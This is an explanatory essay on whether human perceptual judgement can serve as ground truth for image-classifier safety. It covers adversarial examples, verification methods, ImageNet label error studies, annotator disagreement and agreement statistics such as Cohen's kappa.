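# Whether human perceptual judgement is a reliable ground truth for judging neural network safety

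## What does it mean to judge a classifier by human perception?

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and returns one category from a fixed list. Most classifiers today are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings a computer adjusts until the outputs fit a large set of labelled example images. Each label gives the category the program should return, and the labels generally come from people. After training, developers run the classifier on images they held back and measure its test accuracy, the share of its answers that match the labels. The label serves as ground truth, meaning that it counts as the correct answer even if the image shows something else.

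Safety becomes a concern when someone wants to use the classifier in a car or a hospital. The usual starting assumption is that a classifier is wrong, and may therefore be unsafe, when its answer differs from what people say the image shows. How much trust this standard deserves depends on what people are doing when they judge the image.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs from Flickr and other websites. Some 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked whether a given thing was present in each photograph, according to *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026), a conference paper on where ground truth comes from. A photograph was included once enough workers agreed, so the label "panda" records agreement among workers about a picture. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of an ImageNet panda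 photograph by roughly the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record, a change that a person cannot see. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of the field, reports that GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet, labelled the original "panda" and the altered copy "gibbon", the latter with high confidence.

### Three roles for human judgement

Sometimes people define the category. A few pen strokes are a drawing of a cat because people see a cat in them, and no expert could overrule them. Handwritten digits are similar, though one could in principle ask the writer which digit was meant. For these categories, human judgement is reliable if people agree with one another, and with their own answers on another day, under ordinary viewing conditions. Such agreement settles the label, because there is no further fact for people to get wrong. If their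 answers vary, the image is a borderline case of the category, and a single label hides that.

In other cases, people's judgements are evidence of a fact that does not depend on them, such as whether a lung contains a tumour or whether a pedestrian is on the road. In these cases, an annotator (a person who labels images) is reliable if their labels match the fact, with separate error rates for misses and false alarms. Agreement is much weaker evidence of reliability here, because ten radiologists who agree about a scan may all have missed the same shadow. Disagreement still proves that there is an error, since two radiologists who contradict each other about the same scan cannot both be right. Högberg and colleagues point out that radiologists also contradict themselves when they read the same image twice.

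Human performance can also serve as the standard a classifier must match. This requires a reliable measurement of how well specific people did on specific images, given a specific amount of time to look. The measurement might be perfectly repeatable and the standard still too low for the job. If the same people also supply the ground truth, every image on which the classifier is right and they are wrong counts against the classifier, so it can never be shown to outperform them. Högberg and colleagues call this a conundrum, and better labelling instructions cannot remove it.

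Writers on the subject easily move between these roles. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) write in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* that a classifier should ideally match "the perception ability and class labels assigned by a human", which treats humans as both a level of performance to match and a source of right answers. The role of human judgement can also change within one example, such as the panda. The animal's species is a fact that a zoo could confirm, but if the pixels are altered enough, the question becomes what the picture now shows, and viewers do settle that.

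### The oracle and its computable substitute

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the ideal standard down as an oracle, an imaginary judge who has the right answer for any image. Treat an image as a list of d numbers and suppose there are C categories. The oracle is then a function

O : ℝᵈ → {1, …, C} ∪ {⊥}

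where ⊥ means that no label applies, as with a page of random dots in a digit-reading task. The classifier is a function f from the same images to {1, …, C}, and an error is any image x with f(x) ≠ O(x). Read literally, this charges the classifier with an error on every meaningless image, because f has no way to return ⊥. Tramèr and colleagues avoid the problem by asking for agreement only on images to which the oracle gives a category.

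An adversarial example, on this account, is an image deliberately altered so that f and O give it different labels. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, prefer a wider definition that covers anything an attacker supplies to cause a mistake, including images that weren't made by altering an original. Both definitions need O, which nobody has. To estimate O for altered digits, Tramèr and colleagues showed them to a group of people and accepted an answer if at least 70% gave it, which is a sensible rule, though they chose the threshold themselves.

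Asking people also does not scale, because no group could label every slight variant of even one picture. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel is a list of 150,528 numbers. If each number can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, the picture has 3¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ variants, a number more than 71,000 digits long.

So researchers replaced the oracle with a test that a computer can run. They fix a perturbation bound ε, the largest change they will allow, and require the classifier to keep giving the original label y for every altered image x + Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε. The bars stand for some measure of size; a common choice is the largest change to any single pixel value. The robust error is the share of test images for which at least one allowed change breaks the answer:

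robust error = 𝔼₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{ f(x + Δ) ≠ y } ]

Robust accuracy is one minus this quantity. In practice, a tester searches for a damaging Δ for each image and reports the share of images for which none was found, so a weak search makes the score too high.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a quick search method, the fast gradient sign method. It computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would push the network further from the right answer, then moves every value by ε in the harmful direction: Δ = ε · sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the cost that training tries to reduce. They attribute the effect of such small changes to the large number of inputs. A unit that multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds up the results can shift by ε·m·n, which is about a thousand times the average weight when ε = 0.007 and n = 150,528. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten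 digits, the method at ε = 0.25 caused one network to misclassify 89.4% of the altered test images. Training the same kind of network on altered images reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Where did the human judge go? Goodfellow and colleagues are candid about it. They compare training on altered images to a procedure in which the program may request labels for new points, except that the human labeller is "replaced with a heuristic labeler that copies labels from nearby points". Copying is legitimate only if

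O(x + Δ) = O(x) whenever ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε,

and Tramèr and colleagues identify this as the assumption underneath the whole definition. It is a claim about people, namely that no change within the bound would alter what they say the image shows, and the tester runs the test without putting it to anyone.

Sometimes the claim hardly needs checking. Goodfellow and colleagues first justify the bound by the precision of the equipment. If a camera or file format would discard a difference, a classifier should not react to it, at least where the classes are well separated. This justifies the change to the panda image, but not ε = 0.25 on MNIST, which is about 64 of the 255 steps between black and white. For that case they argue in a footnote that the digits are essentially ink or no ink, and add that human observers can read the altered ones without difficulty. The argument now relies on human readers instead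 of sensor precision, and Tramèr and colleagues later built digits within bounds of this size that most people read as a different number.

Learning theorists have separate names for the ideal and its substitute. Both are defined over a ball containing all images within the bound around the original. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) distinguishes "exact in the ball" risk, where the classifier must match the true label at every point, from "constant in the ball" risk, where it must give the original's label at every point. The constant version is popular because it requires only one label per ball, but it can count a perfect classifier's correct answers as errors. For example, if numbers above zero are labelled "positive" and the bound is 1, then 0.5 can be moved to −0.5. A perfect classifier correctly changes its answer to "negative" and fails the constancy test. *Sample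 Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) describes the constant version as guaranteeing a certain stability, perhaps with some loss of accuracy, whereas the exact version depends on the existence of a true labelling function.

### How the assumption enters safety verification

Formal verification means proving that a program meets a written specification, rather than only testing it on samples. Image classifiers are hard to verify this way because nobody can specify in pixel values what makes something an automobile. Huang and colleagues use human perception as the specification instead. They posit a function f that "models the human perception capability" and treat the network as an approximation of f, learned from a finite number of labelled images.

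The procedure starts with one image x. The user specifies a region η around it and a family of manipulations, such as scratches or changes of camera angle and lighting, after which a human would still assign the same class. The software tries combinations of small steps through the region. If the network assigns a different class anywhere, the software outputs that image. If an exhaustive search finds no change, the network counts as safe for x. The search can also run on activations, the intermediate values that the network computes between input and answer. If α_x,k denotes the activations of image x at layer k, and n is the output layer, the network is safe for x and η when every activation α_y,k in the region around α_x,k leads to the same class, α_y,n = α_x,n.

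That formula does not require the classification to be correct. A network that returned "gibbon" for the panda and all its neighbours would count as safe at that point. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) summarises this notion of safety as invariance of the outcome within a small neighbourhood.

Human judgement enters Huang and colleagues' method only as an assumption. They assume a region in which all points "are indistinguishable by a human, and therefore have the same true class". For the deeper layers, they assume that the region contains activations that a human observer believes are close enough to deserve the same class. This is odd, because people cannot see an activation until it is turned back into an image. In their experiments, they derived the regions from the network's own activations. For MNIST, the software picked up to 150 of the 21,632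 activations in the first hidden layer, favouring those furthest from the layer's average, and let each vary by up to 1 in either direction. Huang and colleagues report no study in which viewers checked that the resulting images kept their class. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they acknowledge that the manipulations led to "human-recognisable modifications".

That admission contradicts the stronger premise but may not contradict the weaker one. A scratched car looks different from a clean one but is still a car. Gilmer and colleagues separate the two conditions, calling a change indistinguishable if nobody can detect it beside the original and content-preserving if the image clearly still shows the same thing. They also doubt that real attackers need their changes to be indistinguishable. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the picture or film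 it off a television screen to get past an automatic copyright filter, because the audience only wants to watch the fight. Safety verification requires only that the content be preserved, but somebody then has to judge whether each kind of change preserves it.

### Misclassification and harm

Huang and colleagues found altered images that changed the classification from boxer to Rhodesian ridgeback and from Great Pyrenees to kuvasz, all dog breeds. Another changed it from a stop sign to a speed limit of 30. Their definition counts all three as equal failures, so a count of errors doesn't show that misreading the stop sign is more dangerous on a road.

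The obvious fix is to assign a loss to each wrong answer. Gilmer and colleagues mention an older framework in which attacker and defender each assign a loss to every possible labelling of an input, but for simplicity they count labels only as right or wrong. They also warn that labelling error may be the wrong thing to focus on if an attacker has an easier route. If a vandal takes down the stop sign, for example, the junction is just as dangerous even though the classifier has made no mistake.

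*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) defines safety by the network's action rather than by the category it assigns. The network, developed by Audi, takes a camera image and computes the next point for the car to steer towards. The requirement has the form "if the road in the image bends strongly to the right, the output must never be to steer strongly to the left". The forbidden outputs are easy to write as inequalities, but a bend in an image is hard to define that way, so the method relies on an oracle, such as a human, to label which training images show one. A second, small network learns to reproduce those labels, and the verification software looks for a case in which the small network detects a right-hand bend while the main one produces a forbidden output.

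With data from a stretch of the German A9 motorway, the method proved that the network would not suggest steering far left on a right-hand bend. The proof holds only while the network's internal values stay within the range seen in training, which a monitor in the car has to check. The method could not prove that the network would never suggest driving straight ahead on such a bend. For some properties, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the small network did little better than chance. It may also fail to flag a real bend, so any proof is only statistical. Defining safety by harm therefore still requires a human judge, but the judge answers a better question, because the curve of a road can also be checked on a map.

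### Is every ground truth a construction?

The oracle definition assumes that a right answer exists. Högberg and colleagues argue that no dataset simply records one. In their view, people construct every ground truth, whether it comes from direct measurement, synthetic data, experts or crowds, through decisions about categories, instruments, labellers and record-keeping, any of which could have been made differently. They object to treating an expert as an oracle who is always right or a sensor that neutrally registers what is there, citing disagreements among medical experts. They propose "situated reliability", the idea that a ground truth is reliable only for a given context.

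One of their cases fully supports the thesis. A team trained a classifier to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types and got 74% accuracy. When they regrouped the same pixels into 5 coarser classes, accuracy rose to 92%. The Martian surface doesn't determine the right number of classes, so the accuracy figure means little until the people who have to land a rover decide which distinctions matter to them.

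Their other cases fit less well. A catalogue of Martian craters counted an impact as "fresh" only if one photograph showed the spot before it and another showed it after. Högberg and colleagues remark that some genuinely fresh craters were probably labelled "not fresh" because the photographs were missing. That remark makes sense only if the date of an impact doesn't depend on the catalogue. The same goes for a widely used mushroom dataset whose maker grouped species of unknown edibility with the poisonous ones. Högberg and colleagues ask whether this introduced errors. It may well have, but only because some of those mushrooms may be harmless to eat, whatever their label.

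There is good support for the claim that people construct datasets and labels, and most users of benchmarks probably underrate it. But it does not follow that labels have no objective truth to match, as the paper's subtitle suggests, and the crater example presupposes that they do. Högberg and colleagues answer the objection that datasets represent natural facts by saying that different choices would have produced a different ground truth. That is true, but the alternatives need not be equally good. A tumour label depends on human choices whether it is based on a tissue sample or a glance at a scan, but when the two labels conflict, the later course of the disease will often show which was wrong.

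A defender of the thesis can answer that an independent check such as a biopsy is also constructed, because a needle samples one spot, a pathologist interprets the slide, and a hospital decides which patients to test. If only suspicious scans lead to a biopsy, tumours that every reader missed never enter the record. This seriously limits what independent checking can show, for pedestrian detection as well as for tumours. A second method is still useful because its errors may differ from those of the first. Högberg and colleagues recommend building several ground truths for one task and comparing a model's results on each. For terrain classes, mission planners can use the spread of scores to see how much the results depend on the scheme they chose. For tumours and pedestrians, somebody should check what was there when the ground truths disagree about an image.

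## How often are the human labels in test sets wrong?

Several teams have re-examined ImageNet's labels, and the way its makers collected those labels explains most of what the teams found. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) describes two stages. First, the makers took 1,000 categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy of meanings, and searched for each category's names on several image search engines, in several languages. For "whippet" they also searched for "whippet dog". Every picture these searches returned got the proposed label "whippet". Then workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, checked the pictures. They saw a grid of pictures with a description of a whippet and ticked the ones that contained one, under instructions to ignore clutter. A picture with enough ticks kept its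 proposed label.

The workers answered yes or no to one suggested label, without knowing what the other 999 were, instead of saying what the picture showed. A worker who sees a small wiry dog and a description of one breed of terrier has little reason to say no, unless they know that the list has 23 other terriers. The label also leaves out other objects in the picture. Workers could accept "desk", "laptop", "keyboard" or "mouse" for a photograph that shows all four, and its label is whichever word the makers were searching for when they found it.

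Tsipras and colleagues measured how strongly the question biases workers towards the proposed label. They took 10,000 pictures from ImageNet's validation set, the 50,000 labelled images that researchers use as a test set because the official test labels are not public. For each picture, they gathered about 14 possible labels, mostly from the guesses of ten classifiers, and asked nine workers the original yes-or-no question about each label. For nearly 40% of the pictures, workers accepted some other label at least as often as the ImageNet label. Some of these pictures contain two objects, but workers often accepted as many as ten labels for a picture in which they saw only one object.

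When other workers saw the likeliest labels side by side and had to choose one for the main object, they settled on far fewer labels. Much of the confusion therefore came from the question rather than the workers' perception. Their choice still matched the ImageNet label on only about 80% of the pictures, even though that label was always an option.

### Counting the errors

Because checking every label by hand is expensive, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a classifier to choose which labels to check. Their method uses the classifier's predicted probabilities to estimate what share of the labels is wrong, then flags that share of the images, starting with those whose given label has the lowest probability compared with the best alternative. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each flagged image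 and said whether they saw the given label, the alternative, both or neither. The label counted as an error if fewer than three of them chose the given label alone. For the two largest sets, the team checked only a sample and extrapolated.

| Test set | Contents | Labels found wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photographs, 10 categories | 0.54% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 1.09% |
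| AudioSet | sound clips | 1.35% |
| Caltech-256 | photographs of objects | 1.54% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 3.90% |
| ImageNet | photographs, 1,000 categories | 5.83% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photographs, 100 categories | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw | quick sketches | 10.12% |

The average error rate is 3.3%, which is a lower bound because nobody checked the images that the classifier had not flagged. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues ran a second study that included unflagged images. Experts reviewed one flagged and one unflagged image from each category where both existed. They looked up categories they didn't know and spent 67 seconds per image, compared with the workers' 5. They found a fault in 16% of the unflagged images they reviewed. Unflagged images make up 89% of the set, so the team raised its estimate for ImageNet from about 6% to nearly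 20%.

That higher figure includes images whose original label was true but incomplete, because both labels applied. These made up more than half of the faults in the unflagged images. If we count only the images for which the experts rejected the original label altogether, and weight the flagged and unflagged groups by size, the rate is about 9%.

*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports a more thorough re-annotation of 625 of the 1,000 categories. Trained annotators had to mark every object on the ImageNet list or say there were none. About 5% of the pictures contained nothing on the list, and roughly 40% needed more than one label. The 5% excludes pictures whose correct label is a different ImageNet category, so it is compatible with the 9%. The 40% is about twice what earlier teams found. People told to look for everything will find more, but pictures in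 the chosen categories may also be more cluttered than the rest. The annotators also saw twenty classifier guesses per picture, which could have influenced them.

### Which faults would more care remove?

The kind of fault in a label matters because different faults need different remedies. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) argue this for annotation in general in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers who had run annotation projects or annotated data.

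Some ImageNet labels are plain mistakes. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, show a feather boa labelled "quill" and a school bus labelled "passenger car". Tsipras and colleagues studied 10,000 pictures, and in 150 of them no worker could find the object the label named. More care removes these errors, provided the annotators can compare labels. Beyer and colleagues built such a procedure. They kept the original label where six varied classifiers all agreed with it, which settled about half of the 50,000 pictures. For each remaining picture, five people saw up to eight candidate labels at once and judged whether each object was present. A statistical method then weighted the answers by each person's estimated error rate. The result, called ReaL (for "reassessed labels"), has 57,553 labels for 46,837 pictures, and the other 3,163 pictures have none.

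When a picture shows several valid objects, however, even careful annotators cannot find a single right label. One ImageNet photograph of a bride and groom is labelled "picket fence", after the fence behind them. Tsipras and colleagues found 2,156 pictures with more than one object, and for 650 of those, most annotators chose something other than the ImageNet label as the main object. Multi-label accuracy addresses this by accepting any label from a list of correct ones. When only the ImageNet label counted, classifiers scored more than 10 percentage points lower on pictures with several objects than on the rest. The difference almost disappeared when any object in the picture counted as correct. Careful annotators can make the list more complete, but usually only by choosing from labels that a classifier has already proposed.

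Overlapping categories are the dataset makers' fault. ImageNet has both "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and both "African elephant" and "tusker", which covers any animal with visible tusks. The workers who had to tell laptop computers from notebook computers got the same Wikipedia link for both. On some of these pairs, none of the classifiers that Tsipras and colleagues examined did much better than chance. A more diligent annotator couldn't either, so fixing the labels requires merging or redefining the categories.

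Some pictures need a specialist to label them. ImageNet has 118 dog breeds, and ornithologists have estimated that at least 4% of its bird pictures have the wrong species. Asking more lay people doesn't help, because they lack the same knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. Beyer and colleagues therefore gave the original label an extra vote on animal pictures, since the search results had often come from specialist websites. Experts can settle most of these cases but not all, because a photograph may not show whether a dog is a crossbreed or whether a stretch of water is a lake or the sea. Careful annotators will still disagree about such pictures, which raises a separate problem of scoring.

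### Trained people against classifiers

In a year-long study, *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020) tested how well people can label ImageNet pictures if they prepare. Three of the team first built the lists of correct labels by judging 182,597 distinct predictions that 72 classifiers had made on about 40,000 pictures. Five team members then trained on pictures outside the test, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories, and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience. In the test, each labelled 2,000 pictures, taking a median of 26 seconds per picture and 36 hours in all.

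The five people scored between 91.9% and 97.3% on the original ImageNet pictures, and the best classifier scored 95.5%. All five people got the same ten pictures wrong, nine of dogs and one of a monkey, while the 27 pictures that all 72 classifiers got wrong mostly showed objects, such as a cup and a nail. On pictures of objects alone, the people scored between 97.0% and 99.1%, and the best classifier scored 95.0%.

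Half of the test pictures came from ImageNetV2, which four of the same researchers had made earlier by repeating ImageNet's procedure with new photographs. Every classifier scored 5 to 8 points lower on these pictures than on the other half, while no person's score changed by more than about 1 point. The people also seem to have known when they were unsure, since they scored at least 97.5% on pictures where the median labelling time was a minute or less. For everyday objects, then, trained and unhurried people are a very good standard, and slow labelling gives some warning that their labels may be wrong.

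The study is circular in one obvious way, because the people tested also helped decide the correct labels. Shankar and colleagues took sensible precautions against this. The three who had judged the predictions stayed away from the pictures for six months, and the two newcomers had never seen them. In the final review of the labels, nobody could see which answers were their own, and classifier predictions were mixed in. One of the newcomers got the best score, so memory of the answers cannot explain the result. Still, the five were researchers who each spent weeks on the task, so they are not typical annotators.

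### The errors that remain

By 2022, classifiers made so few apparent errors that each one was worth examining. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes of a large classifier with 96.3% multi-label accuracy. Five reviewers looked at every answer that no earlier classifier had given, and discussed each one they disagreed on. In one case, the classifier had answered "taxi" for a yellow car with no taxi sign. The reviewers identified the city from a bridge in the background, then found photographs of taxis there that were the same model and had the same style of number plate.

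The reviewers struck out 298 of the 676 mistakes, about 44%, because the classifier was right, the picture was unclear, or the label was wrong. This raised the classifier's accuracy to 97.9%. They rated about 40% of the other 378 mistakes as major, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find the answer obviously wrong. For example, the classifier labelled a lump of dough "jigsaw puzzle". Human judgement thus worked well here, both in identifying many answers wrongly counted as mistakes and in confirming that some errors were real and obvious.

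A second classifier, Greedy Soups, reached 98.6% after the same kind of review. It also scored 98.6% on the 1,000 original ImageNet pictures that Shankar and colleagues used, against 97.4% for the best of the five people. That person still scored higher on objects, at 99.0% to the classifier's 98.8%, a difference of about one picture. These scores date from 2022, so they are best read as a minimum for current classifiers on corrected labels.

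*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026) presents ReImageNet, an improved annotation of ImageNet's validation set with several labels per picture, a box around each object and revised category definitions. The paper also traces how ImageNet's labelling errors have passed into other test sets derived from it.

Wrong labels are most common in test sets made from pictures that classifiers get wrong, such as ImageNet-Hard. Using the ReaL annotations, *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that human raters had accepted none of the proposed categories for 39% of the ImageNet-Hard images it could match, compared with 6% of the whole ImageNet validation set. This increase is to be expected, because a good classifier will seem to fail on nearly every picture whose label is wrong. Selecting for failures therefore keeps those pictures and removes most of the correctly labelled ones. If it kept all of the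 mislabelled 6% and one in ten of the others, the mislabelled share would rise to about 39%. A low score on such a set may therefore reflect wrong labels more than mistakes by the classifier.

*Hard or Mislabeled?* used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to check the labels of images that humans had not re-annotated. The models missed many wrong labels, and their error rates varied with the kind of image. After correction for those error rates, the estimated share of wrong labels ranged from 32% to 72%, depending on which of four image sets was used to calculate the correction. That range is too wide for current AI models to replace human reviewers.

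### Can wrong labels reverse a ranking?

They can, as an invented example shows. A test set has 1,000 images, and 40 of them have a wrong label. Model A is truly right on 970 images, 38 of which are mislabelled, and it never repeats a wrong label. It gets credit for 970 − 38 = 932 images and scores 93.2%. Model B is truly right on only 955 images, 10 of which are mislabelled, but it repeats the wrong label on the other 30. It gets credit for 955 − 10 + 30 = 975 images and scores 97.5%. The worse model appears to be better by more than 4 points. In general,

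measured score = true accuracy − r + w,

where r is the share of images on which the model is right and the label wrong, and w is the share on which the model repeats a wrong label. If two models have the same r and w, the errors lower or raise both scores equally and the ranking survives. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the measured gap between two models can differ from the true gap by at most 2η. Here that limit is 8 points, and the actual shift is 5.8.

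Reviewing apparent mistakes, as Vasudevan and colleagues did, may not repair this. If reviewers check only Model B's 25 apparent mistakes, they will find the 10 mislabelled images on which it was right and raise its score to 98.5%, but miss the 30 wrong labels it repeated. If they also check Model A's mistakes, they will find all 40 bad labels, and the scores become 97.0% for A and 95.5% for B. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never review a mislabelled picture if every classifier repeats the wrong label. Their starting labels did at least come from a review of many earlier classifiers.

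Classifiers pick up the habits of the people who labelled their training images. Beyer and colleagues looked at pictures in the category "desktop computer", most of which also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the original ImageNet label about 30% of the time. Two strong classifiers matched it 71% of the time, evidently because they had learned which of the objects ImageNet's makers tend to name.

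Northcutt and colleagues tested whether correcting labels reverses the ranking of 34 classifiers. On the 1,428 ImageNet pictures for which workers had agreed on a replacement label, switching to the new labels nearly reversed the ranking. NASNet-large, a big network, fell from 1st place to 29th, and ResNet-18, a small one, rose from last to 1st. Part of this is probably an artefact of how the pictures were selected. ResNet-50 had flagged them as possibly mislabelled, and the group included only those for which workers preferred the label it suggested. That favours ResNet-50, which rose from 20th place to 2nd, and perhaps its smaller relative ResNet-18 too.

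Correcting the labels left the ranking on the full test set essentially unchanged. Correctable errors made up only 2.9% of the images in that comparison, and would have had to reach about 9% for ResNet-18 to overtake ResNet-50. Shankar and colleagues also saw few changes of rank among their 72 classifiers when they switched to multi-label accuracy. Among the 30 classifiers that Beyer and colleagues list, only two neighbouring pairs change places. The reversal in the invented example is possible, but nothing like it has happened to ImageNet's overall rankings.

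Label errors distort the size of accuracy differences between classifiers much more than they distort the ranking. Among the weaker half of the classifiers that Beyer and colleagues tested, each point gained on the original labels came with a gain of 0.86 points on ReaL, compared with 0.51 among the stronger half. The most accurate single classifier, Noisy Student, led the next one by 0.83 points on the original labels but by 0.01 on ReaL. Both classifiers agreed with ReaL slightly more often than the original ImageNet labels did (about 90.5% against 90.0%). Differences of less than a point between strong classifiers on the original labels therefore mean very little.

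A safety case usually depends on how often a classifier is wrong, much more than on how it ranks against other classifiers. Suppose a developer has to show an error rate below 1%, and 5% of the test labels are wrong. A perfect classifier would score 95% and fail. Any classifier that scored higher would have to match some of the wrong labels.

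## How should a classifier be scored when annotators disagree?

Suppose ten people look at a dim photograph of a roadside. Eight say a dark patch is a shadow, and two say it is a pedestrian. Measuring accuracy requires one correct answer per image, so someone has to reduce these ten answers to a single label. If the two are right but the label follows the majority, a classifier that answers "shadow" will be scored as correct despite making a dangerous mistake.

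### Why people disagree

One of the ten annotators may have made a mistake because they were tired or misclicked. The image may be ambiguous because a patch twenty pixels high holds too little information. The categories may be unclear, for example if the instructions don't cover a patch that includes both a person and their shadow. Or the annotators may differ in expertise, for example if two of them have spent years reviewing night-time footage.

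| Cause | A sign of it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | The same person gives a different answer later | Several answers per image, or a second look |
| Ambiguous image | Experts stay split, and individuals waver | A better image, or evidence from outside it |
| Unclear category | Each person is consistent but applies their own definition | A more exact definition |
| Differing expertise | Experts agree with one another and differ from novices | Training, or expert annotators |

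All four causes produce a split vote, so it is easy to apply the wrong remedy. Harvey and colleagues cite a study of annotation managers who treated all low agreement as error, rejected the work of large numbers of annotators and refused to pay them. Widespread disagreement more likely points to a fault in the images or the instructions. Asking an annotator the same question twice would help identify carelessness, but researchers rarely do it. Harvey and colleagues cite a count that found 56 papers reporting such a check in an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing.

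### How often people disagree about everyday pictures

Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, measured how much people disagree about the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image, and called the dataset CIFAR-10H. Each of 2,571 online workers sorted 200 images by clicking one of ten category names. To catch careless workers, the team included an obvious image every 20 trials and dropped the 14 people who got fewer than 75% of them right. The judgements give each image a label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each category.

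People largely agree on most of the images in CIFAR-10H. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) scored each image's label uncertainty, which is low when nearly everyone chose the original label, and more than 80% of the images scored below 0.1. The paper also found that as classifiers become more accurate, the images they still get wrong have higher label uncertainty. The measured error rate of a more accurate classifier therefore depends more on how the tester treats images that people also find hard.

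Some of this disagreement arises because the pictures are only 32 pixels wide. Peterson and colleagues chose CIFAR-10 partly because low resolution makes people's answers vary. A deer that looks blurry at this size was probably easy to recognise for the person who photographed it.

### The human noise ceiling

Disagreement limits how well anything can predict individual people's answers, and the best achievable score is called the human noise ceiling. Suppose annotators split 60 to 40 between "cat" and "dog" on an image. A classifier can match at most 60% of them, by answering "cat". Two people drawn independently both say "cat" 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6) and both say "dog" 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), so they agree 52% of the time.

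The classifier beats the average pair of people by 8 points without having seen anything they missed. It wins because it never gives the minority answer. The same holds for any split. If pₖ is the share of people who choose category k, then

best possible match = max pₖ, and match between two people = Σ pₖ²,

and the second can never exceed the first. The ceiling for a whole test set is the average of max pₖ over its images.

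Sucar, del Burgo and Serrano-Pérez (2026), in *Deep learning from the crowd*, measure how far volunteers agree about a galaxy's shape by summing the squared vote shares (Σ pₖ²), which they treat as an approximation for cases where only the shares are known. If ten people vote 6 to 4, for example, the formula gives 52%, but 42 of the 90 ordered pairs of different people agree, which is 47%.

Small panels also make the ceiling look too high. If the whole population is split evenly on an image, the true ceiling is 50%. But when three annotators choose between two labels, the majority share is always at least two thirds and averages 75%.

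The ceiling applies only to agreement with annotators. If the animal is a dog, a classifier that labels it correctly will match 40% of the annotators, which is below the average rate of agreement between two annotators.

### Cohen's kappa

Raw agreement also misleads when one category is rare. Suppose two doctors each examine the same 100 scans and flag 10 as diseased. They both flag 5 of the scans and both clear 85, so they agree on 90%. But two doctors who each flagged 10 scans at random would be expected to agree on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance they achieved:

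κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For ordered grades, researchers often use quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size. Calling severe disease "mild", two steps away, then counts four times as much as calling it "moderate".

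### What adjudication changed in eye screening

Doctors grade photographs of diabetic retinopathy, retinal damage caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale from none to proliferative. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) report that earlier studies found kappas between 0.40 and 0.65 for pairs of graders. They had three retinal specialists independently grade a set of photographs, 1,813 of which were clear enough to grade fully. The specialists then discussed every image they disagreed on until they reached a consensus, a procedure called adjudication.

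The specialists' consensus was that 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. Working alone, they had caught between 74.4% and 82.1% of these cases, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of the other images. Their majority vote included 88.1% of the cases, and they identified the other 25 only through discussion.

A single dissenting vote could be worth investigating. Adjudication changed the majority grade on 113 images and raised it on 97 of them, including 22 that went from no disease to moderate disease. The panel discussed only images on which its members disagreed, so in those 22 cases one specialist had presumably reported disease and been outvoted by the other two.

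The team also compared the consensus with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, and a specialist assigned a cause to each of the 193 differences. Missed microaneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) accounted for 36%. Another 20% involved artefacts, such as dust on the lens that looks like a lesion. In 16%, the doctors disagreed over whether a spot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can determine whether the grade is mild or moderate. The retinal specialists also found the official definitions ambiguous in places, and many of their own disagreements disappeared once they had agreed on more exact definitions.

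Two graders with the same kappa can make very different errors. One ophthalmologist and the team's neural network both had a weighted kappa of 0.84 with the consensus. The ophthalmologist caught 75.2% of the moderate or worse cases and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the other images. The network caught 97.1% and raised false alarms on 7.7%, because the team had set it to miss as few cases as possible. A patient with early disease would be much safer being screened by the network.

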